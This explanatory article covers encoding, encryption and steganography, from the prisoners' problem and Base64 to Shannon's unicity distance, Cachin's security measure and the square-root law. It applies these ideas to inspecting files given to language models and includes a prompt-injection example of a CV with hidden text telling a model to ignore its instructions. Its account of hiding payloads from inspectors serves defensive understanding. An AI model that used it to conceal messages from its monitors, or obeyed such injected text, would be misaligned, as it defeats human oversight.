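# Encoding versus steganography: whether a hidden message can be decoded, and whether its carrier gives an inspector anything to see

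## What it means to hide a message in an input

Someone who wants to keep a message from a third party can disguise its content with encoding or encryption, or disguise its existence with steganography, a word from Greek roots that mean "covered writing". Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1999) report in their survey *Information Hiding* that John Wilkins still preferred hiding to ciphering in 1641, because a hidden letter arouses less suspicion. They give the modern example of an encrypted email from a defence contractor's employee to a hostile embassy, which is suspicious even if nobody can read it.

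The distinction now matters for language models, the programs behind chat assistants. People give these programs emails, web pages and office files that strangers wrote, and those strangers may have included text they didn't want the user to notice.

The payload is the message that someone wants to deliver without an inspector reading or noticing it. The carrier is the object that transports the payload, such as a text, an image or a list of numbers, and the cover is that object before the payload is added. The inspector is the person or system that examines the carrier in transit. An inspector has two questions to answer, and the answers vary independently. The first is whether everyone, only the holders of a key, or no one can decode the payload. The second is whether the carrier gives a signal, meaning any feature that makes a payload more probable than it was before the inspection.

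### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, set out the standard model of steganography in 1983. As Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) retell it in *On The Limits of Steganography*, Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. All their letters pass through the warden, Willie, who will put them both in solitary confinement if he detects any encrypted message. Alice is the sender, Bob the receiver and Willie the inspector. Even an unbreakable cipher would not help the prisoners if Willie could see that they were using one, so they have to hide their ciphertext inside a letter that looks innocent. Anderson and Petitcolas also assume that Willie knows the method but not the secret key that Alice and Bob share.

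Simmons's own warden let the letters through partly because he hoped to forge one and fool a prisoner. The prisoners therefore insisted on authentication, extra data that prove who wrote a letter, and the warden insisted on being able to read everything. Simmons later wrote in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that the hidden channel lay in the authentication data. The prisoners could use some of those bits for a covert message, which reduced their protection against forgery by the same number of bits and left the open text unchanged.

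The prison story had a practical origin. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would transmit, say, the number of missiles but not their location. According to Anderson and Petitcolas, Simmons used the story as a ruse to interest academics in the then-classified problem of how one country's equipment might smuggle forbidden data past the other's monitors.

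A passive warden watches the traffic and raises an alarm when he finds something unauthorised. An active warden alters the traffic to remove any covert message, whether or not he has found one. Twentieth-century postal censors acted as active wardens when they deleted lovers' X's from letters, moved the hands of watches in shipments and reworded telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient gave the correspondents away by replying to ask whether father was dead or deceased.

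Active wardens who distort letters to destroy hidden messages also damage innocent mail. Anderson and Petitcolas suppose there is a limit to how much a warden without hard evidence against a prisoner can distort his letters before violating his rights. Within that limit, if Alice, the sender, can add a certain amount of noise to a picture without spoiling it, so can Willie, the warden.

### One message in four forms

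Suppose Alice wants to tell Bob MEET AT NOON. If she writes it in plain text, Willie, the inspector, sees the message and reads it.

She can first put it through Base64, a common way to represent arbitrary data as printable characters. This is encoding, which rewrites a message by a public rule that needs no key. Base64 splits every three bytes, or 24 bits, into four groups of six bits and replaces each group with a character from a table of 64 (Josefsson, 2006, *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*). The letters M, E and E have the bits 01001101 01000101 01000101. In groups of six these are 010011 010100 010101 000101, or 19, 20, 21 and 5, which correspond to T, U, V and F in the table. The whole message, twelve characters including spaces, becomes TUVFVCBBVCBOT09O.

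Willie cannot read that at a glance, but he can see that it is not English, and anyone with the table can reverse it. Josefsson warns that such encodings hide a password from the eye without protecting it, and mentions users who revealed a password by reporting the details of a network exchange that contained it in encoded form. The encoded text also has a characteristic distribution of characters, which can itself reveal that the text is encoded.

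In the third form, Alice encrypts the message, rewriting it by a rule that depends on a secret key. Suppose she and Bob share the random letters XQKDRMBHZC. She drops the spaces from her message and adds each key letter to the matching letter of the message, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z. M is 12 and X is 23, so their sum is 35, which wraps around to 9, or J. The result is JUOWRFOVNP. Bob subtracts the key and reads the message. Trying every key would not help Willie, because XQKDRMJHTY would turn the same ten letters into MEETATFOUR. (Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that a random key as long as the message and used only once is safe against an opponent with any amount of computing power.) However, Willie can still see that a letter home contains a line of gibberish, which is enough for solitary confinement even if he can't read it.

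The fourth form is a sentence: "Mum enjoyed every trip abroad; the neighbours only observed nothing". Its initials spell MEETATNOON. This is an acrostic, a very old device; Petitcolas and colleagues repeat the story of a monk who put his lover's name into the first letters of successive chapters of his book. Willie sees some family news. No key protects the payload, so Alice depends on Willie not thinking to read the initials. If he does, he can recover the whole message in a few seconds.

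That gives little protection, because people do not normally write that the neighbours "only observed nothing". Petitcolas and colleagues note that prisoners of war who hid Morse code in the lettering of their letters home had the same problem, because the cover text was laborious to write and often sounded strange. Censors intercepted many such messages in both world wars. An active Willie can also spoil the acrostic without suspecting it is there. If he replaces "trip" with "journey", Bob gets MEEJATNOON, and a few more such changes make the message unreadable.

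JUOWRFOVNP is unreadable but conspicuous, while the sentence about Mum is readable but would be inconspicuous if it were better written. Base64 is the worst choice for Alice because it is both readable and conspicuous. The prisoners in the standard story combine encryption with hiding. If Alice wrote a sentence whose initials were JUOWRFOVNP, Willie could check the initials, but he would still have to decide whether they were any stranger than those of a sentence with no hidden message. Formal definitions of steganographic security rest on this kind of comparison.

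### From the file to the model

Unlike Alice's letter, which only one person handles, a file that someone uploads to a chat assistant goes through several programs, and each outputs a different version of it.

The file arrives as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255. For text, a further rule maps bytes to characters. The most common rule is UTF-8, which gives each character one to four bytes. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) reports that 98.5% of websites use it. In UTF-8, M takes one byte, and अ, the first letter of the *Rigveda* in the Devanagari script, takes three.

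Office documents are more complicated. Each is a compressed archive of many parts, some containing text and others formatting, which a program such as Word or Excel combines into the page a person sees. The model usually receives text extracted from the file instead. An application can also convert the pages to images for a model that accepts them, but extraction costs roughly a hundredth as much, according to Li (2026) in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*. The extractor has to determine which parts of the file to read, whether to apply the display rules, and how to order text scattered over a slide. Other applications parse the input into named fields, such as the sender and date of an email.

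Excel and an extractor may present the same file differently even when nobody intends any harm. In Li's example, a budget's total is stored as 1,000,000 under an ordinary number format that shows figures in thousands. A person who opens the file sees $1,000, but widely used extractors ignore the format and output 1,000,000. Li examined ten extractors and found 31 kinds of place in office files where the output of at least one differs from what a person sees. In 19 of these, the extractor outputs content that a person cannot see, and in the other 12 it omits content that a person can see.

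The text next goes to the tokenizer, which cuts it into tokens, the units from a fixed vocabulary that the model computes with. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, the documentation of a tokenizer library, lists four steps: the tokenizer normalises the text, splits it roughly into words, breaks the words into smaller pieces and maps these to numbers, then adds any special markers the model needs. Normalisation rewrites the text into one standard form, which removes variations that could hold a payload. Hugging Face's *Components* gives lowercasing as a common example and describes normalisation as optional, so two models can receive different tokens from the same text.

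Lowercasing would destroy Alice's Base64 message but not the one hidden in the initials of her sentence about Mum. Base64 treats capital and small letters as different characters, so the lowercased string tuvfvcbbvcbot09o no longer decodes to MEET AT NOON. A normaliser can therefore do what an active warden does, even if nobody planned it.

Tokens do not always line up with characters either. In one vocabulary that Firestone and colleagues examined, the three bytes of that first letter of the *Rigveda* are split between two tokens, and the first token does not represent any character on its own. A check that receives tokens therefore works on different units from a person who reads letters.

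### Prompt injection

The application joins the file's tokens to those of its developer's instructions and the user's request, and the model receives them all as one sequence, the prompt. This allows prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material the model was only meant to process, and the model follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has added hidden text to his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview.

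A database can keep commands and stored data apart by design, but David C argues that a language model has no such boundary because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. He doubts that anyone will fully fix this. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the instructions into the prompt, from indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions are in an outside source such as an email, a document or a calendar invitation. The CV is an example of indirect prompt injection.

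Injection and hiding are different, although they often occur together. An email can contain an injected instruction in plain view, and the budget in Li's example misleads a model without containing any instruction.

### Where a check can stand

An inspection layer is a check that a system runs on an input before the model acts on it. It can run at several points along the input's path, and its position determines its inspected view, which is the form of the input it receives.

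| Position of the check | Inspected view | What the view lacks |
|---|---|---|
| On the file as it arrives | Raw bytes, including markup and fonts | The page as a person sees it |
| At a human reviewer's screen | Rendered page | Hidden text, and stored values behind display formats |
| After extraction or parsing | Plain text or named fields | Fonts, layout and whatever the extractor skipped |
| After the tokenizer | Tokens | Variations that the normaliser removed |
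| Between the model's output and any action | Proposed answer or action | The input itself |

Systems often combine several of these. Google describes classifiers for its Gemini assistant that look for malicious instructions in emails and files and filter them out. The system also removes suspicious links from the answer and asks the user to confirm risky operations, such as deleting a calendar event. Google also surrounds the content with reminders to the model to keep to the user's task, which steers the model but involves no inspection.

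*CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections hidden in PDF files, reports that most defences run after text extraction. By then the software has often reduced the document to plain text, and the defence may no longer have the evidence from fonts and file structure that would show why a passage is suspicious.

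## Encoded and encrypted messages: the content is disguised, the existence is not

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon distinguished three kinds of secrecy system and limited his mathematical analysis to the third. Concealment systems hide the existence of the message, for example with invisible ink, an innocent text or a fake cryptogram wrapped around the real one. Privacy systems, such as speech inversion on a telephone line, keep the message from anyone who lacks the matching equipment. "True" secrecy systems hide the meaning of the message by cipher or code, but not its existence. For these, Shannon assumed that the enemy has any equipment needed to intercept and record the transmission.

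Shannon treated only "true" secrecy, calling concealment "primarily a psychological problem" and privacy a technological one. He did not elaborate, but the structure of his theory suggests a reason. Shannon calculated what an enemy should believe after seeing a cryptogram, which requires a list of the possible messages and keys, each with a probability. Whether a censor becomes suspicious of a letter about Mum's travels depends on what he expects prisoners to write and how carefully he is reading that day, and Shannon's lists don't include those factors. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Codes and Ciphers (Cryptology)* (1956) also set concealment aside. It mentioned concealment as a less important third category beside codes and ciphers, but did not discuss it further.

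Classical cipher theory therefore assumes that an inspector has already noticed the message, and deals with how much of it he can read.

### What a key adds

Shannon defines a secrecy system as a family of transformations that turn possible messages into possible cryptograms. Each transformation has a unique inverse, so anyone who knows which one the sender used can recover the message. The key determines which transformation is used, and each key has some probability of being chosen. The Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, has 26 transformations. Simple substitution, which replaces each letter throughout with a fixed substitute, has 26! (about 4 × 10^26), one for each way of rearranging the alphabet.

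Shannon defines the system as the whole family of transformations, even though Alice uses only one for any given letter, because Willie doesn't know which one she used. The keys she might have chosen matter as much to him as the one she did choose. Shannon compares this to chess, where threats that nobody carries out largely control the game. A system with a single transformation has only one key and "has no secrecy", because the enemy has the same information as the intended reader and can simply apply the inverse.

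Base64 is a system of this kind, so Bob has no advantage over Willie. Of Shannon's three types, it is closest to the telephone equipment, because it stops only people who lack a decoder, and anyone can get one for free.

Alice might try to do better by inventing an encoding and telling only Bob. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs explained why an army should not rely on this. The second of his six requirements for a military cipher is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. He meant secrecy of the tables, dictionaries and machines, not of the key. An army has to give this material to many people, and it may lose a set in any engagement even if every officer is loyal. Correspondents can memorize a key and change it when they like. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern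 version, in which security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

Shannon likewise assumed that the enemy knows the system. He answered the objection that real codebreakers often don't by saying that uncertainty about the type of cipher can count as part of the key. If Willie can't tell whether Alice replaced her letters or reordered them, he can treat the two methods as one larger system in which part of the key specifies the method. On this view, Alice's private encoding is a system with a small key that she can't easily change. Once Willie works out the encoding, he can read every message she has sent or will send with it.

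### Recognising and reading an encoding

An inspector can recognise a keyless encoding, reverse it and read the result. Recognising it takes some care, because a lot of ordinary text has the right form. Leaving padding aside, a string is valid Base64 if all its characters are in the table of 64 and its length is a multiple of four. Every unaccented English word of four or eight letters therefore qualifies. So does "Responsibilities", which has sixteen letters, the same length as TUVFVCBBVCBOT09O, the encoded form of MEET AT NOON. A filter that flagged every valid string would flag something in almost every paragraph.

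An inspector can distinguish an ordinary word from a Base64 message by decoding it. In lower case, "responsibilities" decodes to twelve bytes, five of which are outside printable ASCII (the basic letters, digits, punctuation marks and space). The other seven are unrelated characters, such as a bracket and a quotation mark. Of the 256 values a byte can have, 95 are printable ASCII, so the probability that twelve random bytes are all printable is (95/256)^12, or about 7 in a million. If the inspector accepts only capital letters and spaces, the probability is (27/256)^12, or about 2 in a trillion. A readable decoding of this length is therefore strong evidence that someone encoded a text, while valid form alone is weak evidence.

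The evidence is much weaker for short strings. Four Base64 characters decode to three bytes, and three random bytes are all printable about one time in twenty. The word "bids" decodes to n'l, which is printable but meaningless. Random bytes are only a rough model of what ordinary words decode to. For example, any lower-case word starting with a letter from g to z decodes to a first byte outside ASCII, because those letters are in the upper half of the Base64 table. An inspector who wants an accurate false-alarm rate should measure it on ordinary text.

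A readable decoding also doesn't show that anyone wanted to hide anything, because email software routinely encodes attachments in Base64 for transport. The inspector has to read the decoded text to tell whether it is a payload or something harmless, such as photo captions.

Decoding Base64 can also lose information. The letter f has eight bits, and two Base64 characters hold twelve, so four bits are left over. A correct encoder sets them to zero and produces Zg==. A lenient decoder ignores them and reads sixteen different strings, from Zg== to Zv==, as the letter f. Josefsson warns that people can use such spare bits to leak information or to make two equivalent strings look different to a program that compares them. Characters outside the Base64 table can be used in the same ways if the decoder skips them. The standard therefore requires decoders to reject these characters unless an application's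 own specification says otherwise, and it permits them to reject spare bits that aren't zero. An inspector who sees only a lenient decoder's output can't see the spare bits or the skipped characters.

### Noticing a ciphertext

A sound cipher leaves the inspector with fewer options. Once Willie notices a line such as JUOWRFOVNP, he can block the letter, pass it, or demand the key from Alice, but he has to choose without knowing what she wrote.

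Some authorities have treated the ciphertext itself as the offence. According to Kerckhoffs, English courts in the seventeenth century still counted correspondence in secret characters as an aggravating circumstance. At the Earl of Somerset's trial for poisoning, Francis Bacon held the earl's habit of writing to his friends in cipher against him. Kerckhoffs also says that in the Middle Ages an unreadable letter was as dangerous to its writer as a compromising one in plain language. Such a strict rule works only where honest people have no reason to encrypt, and on most computer networks they now have one.

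### How much ciphertext determines the message

Unless the key is as long and as random as the message, the ciphertext gives away some information about the message. Each additional letter rules out some keys, because they would turn the ciphertext into nonsense. Shannon used the term "unicity distance" for the length at which only one solution remains.

Shannon calculated it from two quantities, H(K) and D. H(K) measures the size of the key, and when all keys are equally probable it is the logarithm of the number of keys. D is the redundancy of the language, meaning how much of each letter a reader could have predicted. A u after a q, for example, is almost entirely predictable. A letter chosen at random from 26 would hold log10(26), or about 1.4, decimal digits of information. Shannon estimated that about half of this is predictable in English, so D is about 0.7 digits per letter.

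Suppose Willie tries every key on a ciphertext of N letters. A wrong key produces a more or less random string, and a fraction of about 10^(−DN) of all strings of that length make sense. The expected number of wrong keys that produce a sensible message is therefore about 10^(H(K) − DN). That number falls to one when N = H(K)/D.

For simple substitution, Shannon's summary gives H(K) as "about 20" and the unicity distance as about 30 letters. But the logarithm of 26! is 26.6, and he uses 26.3 elsewhere in the paper. Dividing 26.6 by 0.7 gives a unicity distance of 38 letters.

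Shannon's rounded answer was nevertheless closer to experience. He reports that a 30-letter cryptogram nearly always has one solution, while it is usually easy to find several for a 20-letter one. The formula overestimates the length because a short message doesn't use the whole key. If the message contains no Z, for example, the substitute for Z makes no difference. Shannon corrected for this by counting the different letters in typical passages and got about 27 letters. Lin (2024), in *Revisiting Unicity Distance*, gives the example ATTACKATDAWN, whose seven different letters use 31.6 of the key's 88.4 bits.

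Lin also tested the formula on passages from six English novels. With a higher estimate of redundancy, 3.2 bits or 0.96 decimal digits per letter, the formula gives 28 letters, but more than 99% of the passages were uniquely identifiable at 18. Lin assumes the codebreaker knows that the message comes from one of those six books, which is far more than Willie knows about Alice's message. An inspector who has to consider everything a person might write should expect to need more than 18 letters.

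Many payloads are shorter than that. Suppose Alice enciphers MEETATNOON by simple substitution and gets QXXBKBJVVJ. Deciphering this with a different key can give SEEMUMANNA, or "See Mum, Anna", because the two messages repeat letters in the same positions. More ciphertext would show which reading is right, but Alice sent only these ten letters. The six different letters in the ciphertext can be replaced in about 166 million ways. With Shannon's D, about one in ten million of the resulting strings would make sense, which leaves roughly 17 readings. With Lin's value, the estimate is 0.04 readings, even though at least two exist. At this length the result depends so much on D that neither estimate is very reliable.

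Willie can still weigh the readings by what he knows of the prisoners, such as whether Alice has a friend called Anna. But he can't determine from the ciphertext alone which message she sent, and this limits what an inspector should claim. Shannon's rule is that a proposed solution is trustworthy if the text is considerably longer than the unicity distance, and highly suspicious if it is about as long or shorter. He was thinking of people who claimed to have found ciphers in Shakespeare's plays proving that Bacon wrote them. An inspector who tries many ciphers on short innocent strings can likewise find an instruction of two or three words that nobody wrote.

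Public encodings are different because there are so few of them. If Willie knows a thousand and considers them equally probable, his uncertainty by Shannon's argument amounts to a key of three decimal digits. He would then need 3/0.7, or a little over four, letters to identify the encoding. In practice he would want a few more, since the formula marks the middle of a transition. Shannon tested a Caesar cipher, for which the formula gives two letters, on a text that began "creas", from the middle of "increases". After three letters, four readings were still fairly probable. After four letters, two remained, and the correct one was the less probable, at 0.37 against 0.63. The fifth letter left only the correct reading.

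The unicity distance also assumes an inspector with unlimited time. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key has an H(K) of 38.5 decimal digits, so about 55 letters of English are enough in theory to determine the message. An inspector still can't read it, because nobody knows a practical way to find the key. A large number of keys doesn't guarantee this difficulty. Shannon calculated that a machine trying a million keys a second would need about 3 × 10^12 years to find the key of a simple substitution, yet people solve such ciphers for fun with a pencil. They start from the most common letters and rule out huge groups of keys at each step.

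### Compression, nesting and jargon

Lossless compression, as in a ZIP file, is an encoding by the definition used here. A good compressor removes the regularities of the text and produces nearly random bytes, so an inspector who relied on statistics alone could mistake a compressed file for a ciphertext. He can usually avoid this by checking for the identifying bytes at the start of common formats and then decompressing the file. Compression that discards detail, as most photographs undergo, can't be reversed and so falls outside the definition.

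Compression has a more serious effect when Alice applies it before a cipher, because it reduces D. Shannon suggested deleting vowels wherever the reader can restore them, which he thought would cut the redundancy by a factor of three or four. The 38 letters needed to solve a simple substitution would then rise to between 114 and 152. If compression removed all redundancy, D would be zero and no amount of ciphertext would single out one message. Shannon thought this impractical for natural languages, partly because the machine would have to store more than an ordinary dictionary and a single transmission error would spoil a whole stretch of text.

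Nested encodings are what Shannon calls a product, in which the output of one system becomes the input of the next. A system with m keys followed by one with n keys has at most mn keys, so two encodings with one key each still make a system with one key. If Alice puts MEET AT NOON through Base64 twice, she gets VFVWRlZDQkJWQ0JPVDA5Tw==, which looks no more like English than a single encoding does and is just as easy to decode. Willie decodes it once and finds sixteen printable characters that are themselves valid Base64.

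If Willie doesn't know which encodings Alice used, he has to search. Twenty encodings applied three deep give 8,000 possible sequences, equivalent to a key of 3.9 digits, so in theory about six letters of English are enough to confirm the right one. Each further layer multiplies the number of sequences by twenty but adds only about two letters to the text he needs. He can often avoid most of the search, because a correct step tends to produce something in a form he recognises. A compressed layer in the middle interrupts this, because he gets unreadable bytes that he must decompress before he can judge them. If one of the layers is a sound cipher, he can remove the encodings around it but go no further, and he may be unable to tell whether what remains is ciphertext or a compressed format he doesn't know.

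A jargon code is harder to classify because Shannon's three kinds overlap, and it belongs to both the first and the third. Suppose Alice and Bob agreed before their arrest that "the neighbours are back" would mean "meet at noon". Encyclopaedia Britannica describes a code as a list of words, phrases and sentences, each with a substitute, of which the correspondents hold identical copies. The substitute may be a group of letters or figures, or another word. The list serves as the key, and Willie can't recover the meaning without it, so the code counts as encryption. If the substitute for "meet at noon" were RXQOB, he would see that the message was encrypted. The sentence about neighbours looks like gossip to him, so the list also conceals the existence of the message.

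An encoded message can even be perfectly secret. Shannon's smallest example has two messages, yes and no, and two equally probable keys. With one key, yes is written as 0 and no as 1, and with the other the digits are swapped, so the enemy learns nothing from seeing the digit. Alice and Bob could likewise toss a coin to decide whether "Mum is well" means go and "Mum has a cold" means stay, or the other way round. Even if Willie knew both phrases and what they were for, reading the letter would not change his estimate of which message Alice had sent. This works only once, because if Willie sees what the prisoners do after a letter arrives, he can work out how the coin fell.

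The list also limits Alice to messages that she and Bob foresaw. Kerckhoffs thought the need to keep the codebook secret was reason enough for an army to reject it. These are small drawbacks for two prisoners who need one short message. A censor who changes a word in an acrostic destroys a letter of the payload, but if he rewrites "the neighbours are back" as "the people next door have returned", Bob will probably still understand.

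## Steganography: the carrier gives no evidence of a message

When Alice writes to Bob that the neighbours are back, she needs Willie, the inspector, to take the letter for gossip, even if he could never work out its hidden meaning. Petitcolas and colleagues base their tentative definition of a secure stego-system, a method of hiding payloads in carriers, on this need. An opponent who understands the system but does not know the key must obtain "no evidence (or even grounds for suspicion)" that a hidden communication has taken place. They assume the opponent knows the method because they apply Kerckhoffs's principle to hiding as well as to ciphers.

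Steganography fails once an opponent has good reason to think that there is a message, whereas a cipher fails when the opponent reads it. Petitcolas and colleagues therefore count detection as a successful attack. Withstanding detection is a stricter standard than withstanding reading, because if Willie could read a payload, he would know that it existed. He can also detect a message that he can't read, as the line JUOWRFOVNP showed.

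Evidence comes in degrees. Suppose Willie thinks that one letter in a thousand contains a payload, and something about today's letter raises his estimate to one in a hundred. He is still 99% sure that the letter is innocent, but he now has grounds for suspicion, so the system has failed by the definition of Petitcolas and colleagues. Few practical methods could meet that standard exactly, and later definitions measure how far a system falls short of it.

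### Hiding by an obscure method

Many older methods depended on inspectors not knowing where to look. In the seventeenth century, Gaspar Schott explained how to hide a message in a music score by making each note stand for a letter. A censor who had read Schott could decode any such score. One who could read music might suspect a message without having read him, since Petitcolas and colleagues suggest that the score would sound bad if played. They think such systems worked only by luck.

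Invisible ink fell into disuse once censors could detect it without knowing which ink a spy had used. Spies first used substances such as milk and urine, and by the First World War chemists had developed sophisticated combinations of ink and developer. "Universal developers" then revealed which parts of a sheet had been wet, from the effect on the surface of the fibres.

Many programs of the 1990s had the same weakness. A digital picture stores the brightness of each point, or pixel, as a number. Changing the last binary digit of that number, from 142 to 143 for example, makes no visible difference, so the programs wrote the message into these last digits. An inspector who knows this can look there in every picture he receives. Alice and Bob can do better by using a shared key to select the pixels, because Willie then won't know which pixels to examine even if he knows the method. Petitcolas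 and colleagues add that a method can help even when the opponent knows it, if searching for the message takes a lot of work and there is a lot of innocent traffic to search.

### Why Alice encrypts the payload first

Suppose Alice ends every letter with either "Love" or "Yours", and has always chosen between them as if by tossing a coin. She and Bob agree that "Love" means 1 and "Yours" means 0. MEET AT NOON takes 96 bits at eight bits per character, so she can send it in the closings of 96 letters.

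If Willie knows the method, he can write down the closings and read the message. Even if he doesn't, he might notice something odd. Only 38 of the 96 bits are 1s, and every byte in this message begins with a 0, so every eighth letter ends with "Yours". If coin flips chose the closings, a given set of twelve letters would all end with "Yours" once in 4,096 tries. The pattern could start at any of eight positions, so it would appear about once in 512 tries.

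Suppose Alice first encrypts the message with a random 96-bit key that she and Bob use only once. The encrypted bits are as random as coin tosses, so her closings have exactly the same distribution as in innocent letters. Willie can still write down 96 bits, but innocent letters would also give him 96 random bits. Trying every key doesn't help him either, because innocent closings would yield the same plausible messages as Alice's. Anderson and Petitcolas require that, to resist a warden who can try every key, a system must have enough plausible messages for each carrier, and their number must not differ in any usable way between carriers with a payload and innocent ones.

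Encrypting the message before hiding it therefore protects its content if an inspector finds it, and also removes regularities that could reveal its presence. Removing them requires a cipher whose whole output looks random, because a file format that labels its contents as encrypted would add its own regularities to the carrier.

Random bits are inconspicuous only where the cover was already random. If Alice normally signs nine letters in ten "Love", sign-offs that vary like coin tosses will stand out. Petitcolas and colleagues describe the same problem in recordings, where simply replacing the last digits of the sound samples causes an audible change. They also note that replacing natural noise may not work in a computer-generated picture, because its colours change too smoothly.

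### Measuring the evidence

*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) credits Christian Cachin with the first information-theoretic definition of steganographic security, in 1998. Cachin treats detection as a statistical test between two distributions. The cover distribution, P_C, gives the probability of each form an ordinary carrier can take. The stego distribution, P_S, does the same for carriers with a payload. Willie has to decide which distribution the carrier he receives came from. He can err by raising a false alarm over an innocent carrier or by missing a payload.

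Cachin measures the difference between the distributions by their relative entropy:

D(P_C‖P_S) = the sum over all carriers x of P_C(x) × log2(P_C(x)/P_S(x))

This relative entropy is the average evidence, in bits, that a carrier without a hidden message gives that it has none. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, in which case the system is perfectly secure. Cachin calls the system ε-secure if the relative entropy is at most ε.

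Suppose a fault in Alice's encryption makes "Love" appear in 56% of her letters instead of 50%. Then D is 0.5 × log2(0.5/0.56) + 0.5 × log2(0.5/0.44), or just over 0.01 bit per letter.

The value of D limits what any test can achieve. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, derives the limit from the information processing theorem. Willie's verdict is computed from the letter, and no computation can make two distributions easier to tell apart than they already were. The relative entropy between his verdicts on innocent letters and his verdicts on letters with payloads therefore can't exceed ε. If α is his false-alarm rate and β his miss rate, this means:

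α × log2(α/(1−β)) + (1−α) × log2((1−α)/β) ≤ ε

If the warden allows no false alarms, α is zero and the formula reduces to log2(1/β) ≤ ε, so the miss rate is at least 2^(−ε). For ε = 0.01 bit, he must miss at least 99.3% of payloads, whatever his method or computing power. If he accepts false alarms on 5% of innocent letters, he can still catch at most about 8% of the letters that contain payloads under the full formula.

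Willie can do much better by judging many letters together. When carriers are independent, their relative entropies add, so 500 carriers at 0.01 bit each give 5 bits. The minimum miss rate is then 2^(−5), or 3.1%, but the actual rate may be higher. In the closings example, a warden who allows no false alarms can never accuse anyone, since an innocent writer could sign any number of letters "Love" by chance.

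If he allows some false alarms, however, the 500 letters are very useful to him. He would expect about 250 to end with "Love" if Alice were innocent and about 280 if she weren't. If he accuses anyone who reaches 265, he will wrongly accuse about 10% of innocent writers and miss about 8% of those who hide messages this way. Whether a 10% false-alarm rate is acceptable depends largely on how many innocent writers he inspects.

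Alice can respond by choosing how to spread her payload over the letters, and Willie by choosing how to combine his evidence from them. Ker studied this contest and reported that it has no "pure" solution, meaning no fixed pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. In 2010 he wrote that nobody yet knew good ways to pool the evidence.

### A warden with limited time

Cachin's limit applies even to a warden with unlimited computing power. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) instead defines security against a warden whose time is limited, as cryptographers usually do for ciphers. The definition takes the form of a game. Willie first collects as many ordinary letters as he likes. He then submits messages of his choice to a sealed source, which sends back letters. The source either hides his messages in those letters or ignores them and sends ordinary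 letters of the same length, and Willie has to decide which it is doing.

Willie's advantage is the difference between the probability that he says "hiding" when the source hides messages and the probability that he says it when the source doesn't. If he says it 51% of the time in one case and 50% in the other, his advantage is 0.01. The system is secure at that level if no warden can achieve a larger advantage within stated limits on his time and on the number and length of the messages he submits.

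This test is demanding because Willie knows exactly which messages to look for. In a standard cipher test, the attacker submits two messages and tries to tell which one the sender encrypted. A system that passes Hopper and colleagues' test also passes the cipher test, but they regard the inability to detect any message as the essence of steganographic secrecy.

They prove that secure systems exist if and only if one-way functions exist, functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Ordinary encryption already depends on such functions, so in this respect hiding a message's existence requires no stronger assumption than hiding its content. The proof also makes assumptions about the carrier. Alice must always have some choice in what she writes next, meaning that no continuation may have a probability of one half or more given the letter so far. She must also have a perfect sampler,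 which lets her repeatedly draw ordinary continuations from the same point in the letter, each independent of the ones before. She draws until she gets a continuation that represents the next bit of her payload under the shared key.

Anderson and Petitcolas imagined a similar system in 1998, in which Alice's word processor beeps whenever a sentence represents the wrong bit, so she has to rewrite about every other sentence. But a person who rewrites a sentence doesn't make an independent draw. Alice's second version will probably avoid the words of her first, and a letter full of second versions may differ from one she wrote straight through. Hopper and colleagues say a real warden would exploit such a flaw, and they call the sampler the weakest point of all their constructions.

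This scheme hides one bit per block of text, so the payload can grow in proportion to the length of the correspondence. With the least varied carriers that the proof allows, about one bit in four comes out wrong because no available continuation represents the right bit. Alice then has to use some of her bits to correct errors.

### The square-root law

Most practical methods change the cover distribution at least slightly. Ker states a square-root law for these methods, under which the amount of information a sender can hide securely is asymptotically proportional to the square root of the space available to hide it in.

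The closings of Alice's letters can show why. When 56% of them are "Love", each letter gives about 0.0105 bit of evidence. If she halves the shift from 50%, using "Love" in 53% of letters, the evidence per letter falls to a quarter of that, about 0.0026 bit. She can therefore write 2,000 letters at 53% and give the same total evidence as 500 letters at 56%, about 5.2 bits. The 500 letters contain about 30 more "Love" closings than chance would give, and the 2,000 letters contain about 60, so four times as many letters allow only twice as many changes. If she kept to 56% for all 2,000 letters, the total would reach about 21 bits, and Cachin's minimum miss rate would fall to about one in two million.

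Ker's simplest theorem concerns a cover of n independent random bits, in which a bit that holds payload has a different probability of being 1 than an untouched bit. The number of 1s in an innocent cover varies by an amount proportional to the square root of n, whereas a payload of m bits shifts the expected number by an amount proportional to m. If m grows faster than the square root of n, Willie can eventually detect the payload almost without error by counting the 1s. If m grows more slowly, no detector can do much better than guess once the cover is large enough.

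The bits of a real picture aren't independent. *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity for Markov Covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extended the proof to covers in which each element depends on the one before, but still assumed that the hiding method makes its changes independently. *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) tested the law on digital images with three real hiding methods and four detectors, and the results closely matched the law as the payload and cover sizes varied. The proofs cover every possible detector but only simplified carriers. The experiments add evidence from real images, though only for detectors that existed in 2008.

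The number of bits that are safe in a particular photograph depends on a constant that the law doesn't specify. This constant is the payload per square root of the cover's size, which Filler calls the root rate in his dissertation. Ker also showed that the law holds only if Alice's secret key is at least proportional in length to the payload. A short key limits the possible hiding places, and Willie can use that to detect smaller payloads.

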